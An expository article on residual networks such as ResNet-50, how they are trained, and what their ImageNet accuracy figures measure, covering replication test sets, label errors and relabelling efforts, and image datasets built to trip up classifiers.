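# Residual networks and deep convolutional image classifiers: reported accuracy and behaviour under small input changes

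## How convolutional classifiers and residual networks work and are trained

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark". For more than a decade the usual classifier has been a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Its millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, are set by training on labelled examples. A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters across an image, layer after layer. A residual network, or ResNet, is a convolutional network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design at Microsoft Research in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and won that year's ImageNet competition with it. Researchers who study image models often use the 50-layer version,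 ResNet-50, by default, partly because it was accurate, took little compute to run and was free to download.

ResNet-50 chooses the correct label from 1,000 options for 75 to 81 percent of ordinary photographs, depending on how it was trained. Yet a change to the photograph that most people would not notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. An image deliberately altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A network can be both accurate and this sensitive, partly because of what it computes and partly because of what the accuracy percentage measures.

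### From a photograph to a label

A computer stores a photograph as an array of numbers. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes the usual layout as height by width by three colour channels (red, green and blue), with brightness levels from 0 to 255. ResNet-50 takes a 224 by 224 pixel input, so one photograph amounts to 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Software first divides them by 255 to put them between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed average for each colour and divides by a fixed spread.

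The first layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, each a block of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. In an operation called convolution, the network multiplies each of the 147 pixel values in a patch of the image by the corresponding weight in a filter and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The filter then moves two pixels along (a "stride" of 2) and the network repeats the calculation until the filter has covered the image. Each filter produces a 112 × 112 grid of sums, called a channel, so the layer outputs 64 channels. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, the layer needs only 9,408 weights, compared with about 121 billion if every pair of input and output numbers had its own weight.

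The convolution is followed by batch normalisation and then a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. During training, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's average over the current batch of images, divides by the channel's standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. At test time it uses averages stored during training, so it only multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. The ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole stack of layers would compute a single linear function, no matter how many layers it had.

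Later layers apply the same operations to the previous layer's channels. At several points, a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the grid (downsampling), while the number of channels grows. The network therefore keeps less detail about position but describes each region more richly. The last convolution in ResNet-50 outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 channels. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions, and a final layer turns these 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each class.

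The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If z_k is the score of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_1000)).

The network predicts the class with the highest score, and accuracy figures do not reflect the size of its lead. Suppose that "Siberian husky" scores 9.1 and "malamute" 9.0. The ratio of their probabilities is then about 1.1 to 1, and any change to the image that raises the malamute score by slightly more than 0.1 relative to the husky score switches the label.

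Convolutional classifiers quickly grew deeper. AlexNet (2012) had 8 layers, VGG (2014) had up to 19, and GoogLeNet (2014) had 22, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues, 2025). GoogLeNet's "Inception" modules run filters of several sizes side by side. ResNets reached 152 layers in 2015, but Wide ResNets partly reversed the trend the next year. *On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) recounts how a much shallower network with more channels per layer could beat a very deep, thin one and needed fewer resources to train. ConvNeXt (2022) kept the convolutional design but adopted details from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

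### The degradation problem

Before 2015, adding layers improved accuracy only up to a point, after which accuracy fell. Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem and isolated it with a controlled comparison. They built "plain" networks, which are stacks of convolutions, with 18 and 34 layers. They then built the same two networks with shortcuts that skip around each pair of layers and add the pair's input to its output. The shortcuts contained no weights, so each residual network had as many parameters as its plain counterpart. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images for which the highest-scoring class was wrong, after averaging the scores over ten crops of each image.

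| Layers | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers the shortcuts made almost no difference to the final error, though training went faster with them. At 34 layers they reduced the error by 3.5 points. The gap between the two plain networks is only 0.6 points, which would be weak evidence on its own. But the 34-layer plain network also did worse than the 18-layer one on its own training images throughout training, which rules out overfitting (memorising training images at the expense of new ones). In principle, a 34-layer network can match any 18-layer one by copying its layers and letting the additional ones pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find a solution that good, and three times as many training steps did not help.

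*Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) reports that plain networks with batch normalisation reached 72.6% accuracy on ImageNet with 50 layers but only 43.4% with 101. ResNets trained with the same optimiser reached 76.3% with 50 layers and 77.9% with 101.

### The residual block

He and colleagues' remedy is the residual block, which computes

y = F(x) + x.

Here x is the block's input array, F stands for two or three convolutional layers with their normalisation, and y is the result, which in the original design passes through one more ReLU. The layers in F have to supply only the difference between the desired output and the input, hence the name "residual". If the block should leave its input unchanged, training needs only to push the weights in F towards zero. Plain layers would have to learn to copy their input through several filters and ReLUs, which is harder. Measurements on trained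 networks fit this account. The layers of ResNets gave smaller outputs than those of plain networks, and each layer altered the signal less in deeper ResNets.

Textbooks and reviews often give "vanishing gradients" as another reason for degradation. Training computes gradients, the derivatives of the network's error with respect to each weight, backwards from the last layer to the first, and in a deep network these can shrink to almost nothing on the way. Bourceanu and colleagues credit ResNet with solving this problem. Kaiming He and colleagues thought it an unlikely cause of degradation, since their plain networks used batch normalisation and they had checked that the gradients kept a healthy size. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, however, cites a mathematical analysis in which gradients explode in deep plain networks with batch normalisation, so the cause of degradation is less settled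 than the fact that residual networks overcome it.

The algebra of the cure is simple. In a follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, left out the ReLU after the addition and wrote the input of any later block L as the input of an earlier block l plus everything added in between:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1}).

Differentiating this gives a gradient with two parts. One passes through the weights of the intervening layers, and the other reaches block l directly, multiplied by 1. A plain network has only the product across its layers, which shrinks to almost nothing when many of the factors are below 1. The team then altered the shortcut in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. The error was 6.61% with the clean shortcut, 12.35% when both the shortcut and the block's own output were scaled by one half,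 and 12.22% with a 1 by 1 convolution on the shortcut. The network with the convolution could represent everything the original could, because the convolution could have learned to pass its input through unchanged. Its training error was still higher, so the problem was in the optimisation. Moving normalisation and ReLU to the front of each block, an arrangement called pre-activation, lowered the error to 6.37% and made a 1,001-layer network practical.

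A residual network can also be viewed as a collection of shallower networks. A signal can pass through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n paths, or 65,536 for the 16 blocks of ResNet-50. In an experiment supporting this view, trained ResNets lost a little accuracy when a single block was removed, while plain networks failed outright when they lost a layer. Dherin and Munn expressed this view as a formula. If a factor λ scales each block's contribution, the output of the stack expands into the input, plus λ times the sum of all single blocks, plus λ² times a sum over all pairs, and so on. The number of terms grows exponentially with depth, which in their account explains why deep ResNets have needed normalisation to keep their outputs from growing without limit. With λ set near 1/√n, they trained deep networks without normalisation and recovered most of the accuracy. They describe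 why depth is so effective as an open question.

Shortcuts are not strictly necessary. *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* trained a 50-layer network without shortcuts or normalisation to 76.0% accuracy, against 76.6% for a ResNet. This required a specially shaped activation function, 180 passes through the data and an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the error. With ordinary gradient descent, the same network reached only 72.3%. The shortcut is best understood as a way to make deep networks easy to train with simple methods, and this has been enough to spread it far beyond image classification. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) calls it a core design principle of both convolutional networks and transformers.

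### The layers of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 uses a cheaper form of the block, the bottleneck. A 1 by 1 convolution first cuts the number of channels to a quarter, a 3 by 3 convolution works on the reduced set, and another 1 by 1 convolution restores the original number so that the addition is possible. Take a block whose input has 512 channels:

- 1 × 1 convolution, 512 to 128 channels: 512 × 128 = 65,536 weights
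- 3 × 3 convolution, 128 to 128 channels: 9 × 128 × 128 = 147,456 weights
- 1 × 1 convolution, 128 to 512 channels: 128 × 512 = 65,536 weights

A ResNet-50 bottleneck block with 512 input and output channels and 128 channels inside has 278,528 weights. Two 3 by 3 layers with 512 channels throughout, as in the last blocks of ResNet-34, have 2 × 9 × 512 × 512 = 4,718,592, about seventeen times as many. Because of this saving, ResNet-50 needs only 3.8 billion multiplications and additions per image, compared with 3.6 billion for ResNet-34 and about five times as many for VGG-19 as for ResNet-50.

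| Step | What happens | Output (height × width × channels) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 64 filters of 7 × 7, stride 2 | 112 × 112 × 64 |
| Max pooling | keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, stride 2 | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| Stage 1 | 3 bottleneck blocks | 56 × 56 × 256 |
| Stage 2 | 4 bottleneck blocks | 28 × 28 × 512 |
| Stage 3 | 6 bottleneck blocks | 14 × 14 × 1,024 |
| Stage 4 | 3 bottleneck blocks | 7 × 7 × 2,048 |
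| Global average pooling | takes the mean of each channel | 1 × 1 × 2,048 |
| Final layer | computes the class scores | 1,000 |

The 50 in ResNet-50 counts the first convolution, sixteen blocks of three layers each, and the final layer. It leaves out four 1 by 1 convolutions on the shortcuts. Where a stage changes the number of channels, these convolutions make a block's input x match the output of its layers, F(x), in size.

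Most people who use ResNet-50 today run a slightly altered version called ResNet V1.5. According to the documentation for *resnet50* in PyTorch, a widely used software library, this version downsamples in the 3 by 3 convolution of a block, whereas the original did so in the first 1 by 1 convolution. ResNet V1.5 has 25,557,032 parameters.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The 1,000 names come from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs arranged by the noun categories of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the yearly competition, explains how they built the smaller set that researchers usually mean by "ImageNet". They chose 1,000 categories so that none contains another. The list is deliberately uneven. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions,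 and the set has 120 breeds in all.

ImageNet's organisers found candidate pictures by entering the category names into several image search engines, with added words and in translation into languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then compared each picture with a definition and voted on whether it showed the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7%. They were checking whether the labelled object was in the picture, not whether other objects were there too. A photograph of a desk has only one label, though it may well show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which are all ImageNet classes.

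The dataset has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The training images came from the existing ImageNet. The organisers collected additional images by the same method and divided them randomly between the validation and test sets. They kept the test labels secret, so nearly every "ImageNet accuracy" in the literature is measured on the validation images.

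CIFAR-10 is a smaller dataset than ImageNet, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in 10 classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The ResNets used for it are also smaller, starting with 16 channels instead of the 64 in ResNet-50, and ResNet-20 has only 270,000 parameters. Experiments on CIFAR-10 therefore take little compute, and researchers try many ideas there first. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents refined a training script until it reached 96% average accuracy in about 25 seconds. A result on CIFAR-10 may not hold for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the input has 49 times as many numbers and the classes are much more alike.

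### Training

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is. The standard loss is cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of about 6.9, and one that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training keeps pushing p higher even when the network already classifies the image correctly.

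Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights. It computes the gradient of the average loss over a random batch of images with respect to every weight, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Momentum carries over a fraction of the previous step, which smooths the path, and weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero. The same calculation, continued one step further back, gives the gradient with respect to each pixel of the image, which training does not need but an attacker can use to alter the image.

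Kaiming He and colleagues used batches of 256 images, a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate that began at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten whenever progress stalled. They trained for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes through the training set. Each time they used an image, they resized it so that the shorter side was between 256 and 480 pixels, cut out a random square of 224 by 224 pixels, flipped it left to right half of the time and shifted its colours slightly. These changes give the network more varied images without new labels and discourage it from tying a class to one position or size. The original recipe uses no other image changes. Researchers call this standard training, in contrast to adversarial training, which generates new attacks on the images at every step.

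Much of that recipe is still used. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) trains its ResNet-50 with the same batch size, initial learning rate, momentum and weight decay. *FlashOptim* (2026) resizes, crops and flips its training images in the same way.

### One network, several accuracies

A better training procedure can raise the accuracy of the same architecture by several percentage points. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, changed only the training of ResNet-50. They reported 75.3% accuracy for the original and 76.1% for PyTorch's older version. Their longest procedure, A1, took 110 hours on four GPUs and reached 80.4%. A3, a 15-hour version, reached 78.1%, and current papers such as *Motivation is Something You Need* (2026) build on it. PyTorch's developers, who worked in parallel and drew partly on *ResNet strikes back*, reached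 a similar result. They now distribute two sets of ResNet-50 weights, an older one with 76.13% accuracy and a newer one with 80.86%.

| | He and colleagues | PyTorch, older weights | PyTorch, newer weights | Wightman and colleagues, A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | up to about 120 | 90 | 600 | 600 |
| Images per step | 256 | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with momentum | same | same | LAMB, suited to large batches |
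| Mixing of training images | no | no | yes | yes |
| Accuracy | 75.3% | 76.13% | 80.86% | 80.4% |

The new recipes share several techniques. Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one into another; both also mix the target labels. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below full certainty. Automatic augmentation applies random changes of colour, contrast and geometry. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) divides the rise of 4.7 points into twelve steps. The largest gain, 1.8 points, came from extending training to 600 passes over the data. The developers warn that this figure overstates the effect of longer training alone, because longer training helps mainly in combination with the stronger augmentation. Resizing test images to 232 pixels before cropping, instead of 256, added 0.2 points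 without any change to the network.

The test procedure can change a network's reported accuracy by about four percentage points. The 2015 ResNet-50 scores 75.3% on a single central crop, 77.15% when its scores are averaged over ten crops, and 79.26% when they are averaged over several image sizes. Comparisons between architectures are also fragile, because the ranking can depend on the training recipe. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. With the recipe they had tuned for ResNet-50, ResNet-50 scored 79.9% and DeiT-S 79.6%. With the one they had tuned for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 scored 79.2% and DeiT-S 80.4%.

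The name "ResNet-50" can therefore refer to different trained models. PyTorch's two sets of weights share an architecture and a parameter count, but they were trained differently and compute different functions, so a measurement of how one responds to small input changes may not hold for the other. Programs that load PyTorch's default weights now get the newer set, but most of the classic experiments predate it.

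### What top-1 accuracy estimates

These percentages are all top-1 accuracies, the share of test images whose highest-scoring class matches the label. The competition ranked its entries by top-5 error. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), the paper that introduced VGG, defines this as the proportion of images whose correct class is not among the five highest-ranked. Top-5 error is more forgiving, which is sensible when a picture shows several objects but has only one label. A combination of six ResNets reached a top-5 error of 3.57% on the test set in 2015, compared with 6.66% for GoogLeNet and 7.32% for VGG the year before. PyTorch's two versions of ResNet-50 have top-5 accuracies of 92.9% and 95.4%.

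Top-1 accuracy estimates the probability that the network will correctly classify a new image drawn from the same process that produced the test set. The estimate has sampling error because a different 50,000 images would have given a slightly different count. For an accuracy p on n images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.76 and n = 50,000, the standard error is 0.0019, and a 95% interval extends about 0.4 percentage points either way. The rise from 76% to 80% is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

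Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with the same recipe and different random seeds. The accuracies ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. Reporting the best of many runs raises the published accuracy by a few tenths of a point without improving the method, so a published improvement of that size deserves some suspicion.

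The accuracy figure is therefore precise only for images drawn in the same way as the test set. The formula also assumes that the images did not influence the network, which is only roughly true because researchers spent years choosing designs and settings by their validation accuracy. PyTorch's developers acknowledge this risk and tried to limit it, for example by choosing the new resize value on one half of the validation set and confirming it on the other. Accuracy is also an average over separate photographs, so it does not measure how the network responds to small changes in any one of them.

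### Measuring a small change

Researchers call the value-by-value difference between a changed image and the original the perturbation. They measure its size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of differences into a single number. Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue levels change from (120, 64, 200) to (124, 61, 200). The perturbation is (4, −3, 0). Its maximum norm, written L∞, is the largest difference regardless of sign, here 4. Its Euclidean norm, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squares, √(16 + 9 + 0) = 5. Since most software scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, researchers usually report these norms as 4/255 and 5/255.

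A perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation norm that a test allows. A budget of 4/255 in the maximum norm means that each of the 150,528 colour values may change by up to 4 levels in either direction, simultaneously. For most photographs the result is hard to tell from the original. A budget is meaningful only if its norm is stated, and figures under different norms are not directly comparable. If every value changes by the full 4 levels, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 255 gives a Euclidean norm of only 1, but its maximum norm is also 1, which is more than sixty times the 4/255 budget.

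Under a small budget that lets each colour value change by at most 4/255, a value that is not close to black or full brightness can take nine levels. If this is true of every value in a photograph, the number of distinct images within the budget has more than 143,000 digits. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, so it depends on the network's answer to only one of these images, the original.

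## Tests on newly collected and relabelled photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection process to test whether networks would classify new photographs from the same source about as accurately as the original validation images. Every network did worse on the new test set, ImageNet-V2, by 11.8 percentage points on average, although the photographs were unaltered. Later researchers traced much of this drop to how the team selected the photographs. Others rechecked the original validation images and found that about 12% of the labels are wrong.

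### Repeating ImageNet's collection

Recht's team searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet had also used, for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at grids of 48 pictures next to the definition of a class and selected the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The grids also included original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for ImageNet too. For each class, the team drew ten new pictures with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. They also reviewed the pictures by hand and removed those with wrong labels. The finished set has 10,000 pictures.

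To find the cause of the drop, the team split it into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one. Let D and D′ be the much larger populations of images that the two collection processes could have produced, and let L be a network's error rate. Then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The drop in accuracy can be split into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the amount by which years of choosing designs by validation accuracy may have inflated that accuracy. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the original and new sets of photographs. The third part is sampling error, which for 10,000 images is at most about 1 percentage point at 95% confidence and 2 points at 99.99%, so chance cannot explain the drop.

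| Network | Original accuracy | ImageNet-V2 accuracy | Prediction of the fitted line | Rank, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 1, 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 64, 64 |

The ranking barely changed, and a straight line describes the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

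For ResNet-152, the line predicts 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. For PyTorch's older ResNet-50 weights, which score 76.13% on the validation images, it predicts about 64.3%.

Each additional point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19). On CIFAR-10, where the team ran the same experiment, the slope was 1.69. These slopes are evidence against adaptive overfitting, because if years of tuning had fitted the designs to particular validation images, the most recent networks should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and his co-workers note that tuning could still have inflated every network's accuracy by the same amount, which would not change the slope.

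The team behind ImageNet-V2 considered the distribution gap the most likely cause, and two further test sets from the same Flickr pool support this. ImageNet-V2 has an average selection frequency of 0.73. When the team required a frequency of at least 0.7 for every picture, the average rose to 0.85 and the loss of accuracy shrank to 3.2 points. When they took the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, the average was 0.93 and the networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original images. Changing the selection rule therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the range across all the convolutional networks they tested, from AlexNet's successors to the best of 2018.

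### The dispute over selection frequencies

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the pictures in ImageNet-V2 were harder to recognise than the originals, although the dataset was meant to match the original in selection frequency. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. The original images had already passed ImageNet's own screening, but the Flickr candidates for ImageNet-V2 had not been screened and included many poor examples. If eight of ten workers select a picture from each group, the Flickr picture is therefore more likely to have scored that high by chance.

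Engstrom's team explain this with two piles of coins. Coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads each time. These coins have the same record as those in pile A, but only about half of them will land heads on the next flip.

In the team's simplified model of the matching, with n workers per picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the new set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unscreened candidates. The numbers α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies among the candidates. If both are 2 and there are ten workers per picture, 71% of the new set resembles ImageNet. More workers reduce the remaining 29%, but never to zero.

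Engstrom's team then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per picture. The original images averaged 85.2% and the ImageNet-V2 images 80.7%, whereas Recht's team had measured 71% and 73%. Engstrom's team next estimated what the networks would score if ImageNet-V2 had the original's selection frequencies. Simple reweighting reduced the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the noise that remains with 40 workers reduced it to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave a gap of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

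Recht's own data support the explanation. When Engstrom's team repeated the matching with five workers per picture, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09. The drop in accuracy on the new images is therefore no longer smaller for more accurate networks, but it is not larger either, so there is still little sign of adaptive overfitting. Part of the remaining 3.6 points may also come from the collection process. For example, two groups of workers, years apart, approved the original images, but only one group approved the new ones.

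The correction changes the explanation of the drop, but ResNet-152 still misclassifies a third of ImageNet-V2. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which humans were about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the original set. When pictures are modestly harder for workers to recognise, the networks' accuracy seems to fall far more than people's.

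Another explanation is that the scoring accepts only one label per photograph. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports that networks still perform well on ImageNet-V2 if naming any object in the photograph counts as correct, and that the usual scoring penalises them for naming an object other than the labelled one.

### Wrong and incomplete labels

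The same problem affects the original validation set. ImageNet's organisers had found very few errors in their own check, but their workers had judged one proposed class at a time. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture of a feather boa labelled "quill", which looks plausible until someone suggests "feather boa". Some classes are also practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

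Beyer's team therefore showed people several possible labels at once, drawn from the predictions of six image models. The team kept the original label wherever all six models' predictions matched it, which left 24,889 images for human review. Five people reviewed each image, answering yes, no or maybe for up to eight labels at a time. The team combined their answers using a method that estimates how reliable each person is. The resulting set, called ReaL (short for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because they received no label.

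A network's answer counts as correct under ReaL if it matches any accepted label. ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 76.10% with the original labels to 82.94% with ReaL, and AlexNet's from 56.36% to 62.88%. The original labels themselves score only 90.02% under ReaL. Noisy Student and BiT-L, two of the best networks of 2020, scored slightly higher than that, so at this level the original labels are no longer reliable for judging which network is better.

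Some of the progress on the original labels also came from learning patterns in how ImageNet was labelled. Most photographs of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that recognised everything and picked one correct label at random would match the "desktop computer" label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, presumably because it had learned which kinds of scene have that label in ImageNet. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the less accurate half of the networks in the study, and 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

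In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) flagged 5,440 validation images whose labels conflicted with a ResNet-50's predictions and showed each image to five workers. For 2,916 of them, or 5.83% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. Experts who spent longer on each image in a sample also rejected 16% of the labels that the method had not flagged, which suggests a total error rate closer to 20%. That figure includes images that show both the labelled object and another one.

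Correcting the errors did not change the overall ranking of 34 networks, but it changed the ranking greatly on the 1,428 images for which most workers preferred the method's suggested label. On these images, ResNet-18 rose from last place to first, and NASNet, a much larger network, fell from first to 29th. Northcutt and his co-authors suggest that larger networks learn the systematic errors in the labels more thoroughly. ResNet-50 also rose to second place, but this is weak evidence because its own predictions were the source of the suggested labels.

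The most thorough relabelling so far is ReImageNet, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation images, studied related classes together and drew a box around every object that stands out at first sight. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images show objects from several classes and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. Even trained annotators make mistakes, and in an earlier case study on difficult images, they accepted suggestions from the AI model GPT-4o in about half of the cases where these differed from their own labels.

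Volkov's team found further signs that networks learn label errors. EVA-02, a vision transformer trained with ImageNet labels, correctly classifies 96.9% of single-object images whose original label is right, but only 35.6% of those whose original label is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, is much less accurate than EVA-02 on single-object images overall, yet it correctly classifies 46.1% of the mislabelled ones. EVA-02's lower accuracy on these images is therefore probably not just because they are harder.

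*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much of ResNet-50's measured error falls on mislabelled images. One ResNet-50 misclassified a quarter of the validation images, and by ReImageNet's annotations 28% of these have a wrong label, which accounts for about 7 of its 25 percentage points of error. The share is higher among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's ImageNet-trained classifiers misclassified, where 61% of those with a clear annotation have a wrong label. Only 11% are correctly labelled images of a single class for which every network named something not in the image. The exact figures depend on the annotators, since ReaL and ReImageNet agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

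### Claims of human-level performance

By some measures, networks were more accurate than people on ImageNet before researchers relabelled the images. The new labels weaken claims that networks had surpassed people, because a network can raise its score by reproducing errors in the original labels that a careful person would avoid. They also show that the best networks make fewer real mistakes than their scores on the original labels imply.

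In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy on 20,000 validation images for which experts had already listed several acceptable labels. The model scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes, and a panel of five reviewed every one. For one image, the panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the city's taxis and confirmed the model's prediction that a yellow car was a taxi.

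The panel decided that 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was right, the case was unclear or the original label was at fault. This raised the accuracy to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

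### ObjectNet and ImageNet-A

ImageNet-V2 imitates the original test set, while two other collections deliberately differ from it. One of them, ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in 2019, consists of photographs that crowdsourced workers took under instructions. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the design controls the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. This prevents a network from relying on an object's usual setting or position. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

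ObjectNet's labels record what the photographer was asked to show, so a label can be correct even if nobody could recognise the object from the picture. Taori and his co-authors mention a re-examination that found possible problems with the labels, but still found a substantial drop in accuracy after allowing for them.

ImageNet-A is a collection of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another and downloaded pictures from Flickr, the nature site iNaturalist and other sources. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one mistaken label could appear for a class and picked clear,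 single-object images by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, and the final set has 80.

The filter kept only images that those two ResNet-50s got wrong, so ResNet-50 scores near zero by design, and its score does not show how often it fails on photographs in general. The result for DenseNet-121 is more informative because this convolutional network had no part in the filtering. It scored about 2%, whereas ordinary networks usually score at least 90% on normal ImageNet images of the same classes. Different convolutional networks therefore share many weaknesses. Hendrycks and his co-workers noticed, for example, that networks associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

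The choice of filter also affects comparisons between networks. Taori's team found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet all perform close to chance on ImageNet-A, while accuracy rises steeply among the better ones. A large gain on ImageNet-A may therefore come partly from no longer making ResNet-50's particular mistakes.

The filter keeps pictures that a network gets wrong, so it might also collect mislabelled ones. When Guo applied a similar filter to ImageNet's validation images, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. The published ImageNet-A has a much lower share, probably because people selected the final images. One annotator found wrong labels in 10% of the 140 images they could decide on (95% interval 5 to 16%).

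### Effective robustness

A network with higher ImageNet accuracy usually also scores higher on new test sets, so its score on a new set does not by itself show whether it is unusually robust to the change. Taori and his co-authors illustrate this with two hypothetical networks. The first falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the new one, and the second falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

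Their solution is to compare each network with the trend. They fitted a curve, β, to 78 networks with standard training, which gives the new accuracy to expect from any given original accuracy. The effective robustness of a network f is the amount by which it exceeds this expectation:

ρ(f) = new accuracy of f − β(original accuracy of f).

Relative robustness is how much a modification changes a network's accuracy on the new test set. Suppose that a modified ResNet-50 scores 77% on ImageNet and 67% on ImageNet-V2. The expected ImageNet-V2 score from Recht's line is 1.11 × 77 − 20.2 = 65.3%, so the effective robustness is 67 − 65.3 = 1.7 points. If the unmodified network scored 64.3% on ImageNet-V2, the relative robustness is 67 − 64.3 = 2.7 points. A useful modification should improve both effective and relative robustness.

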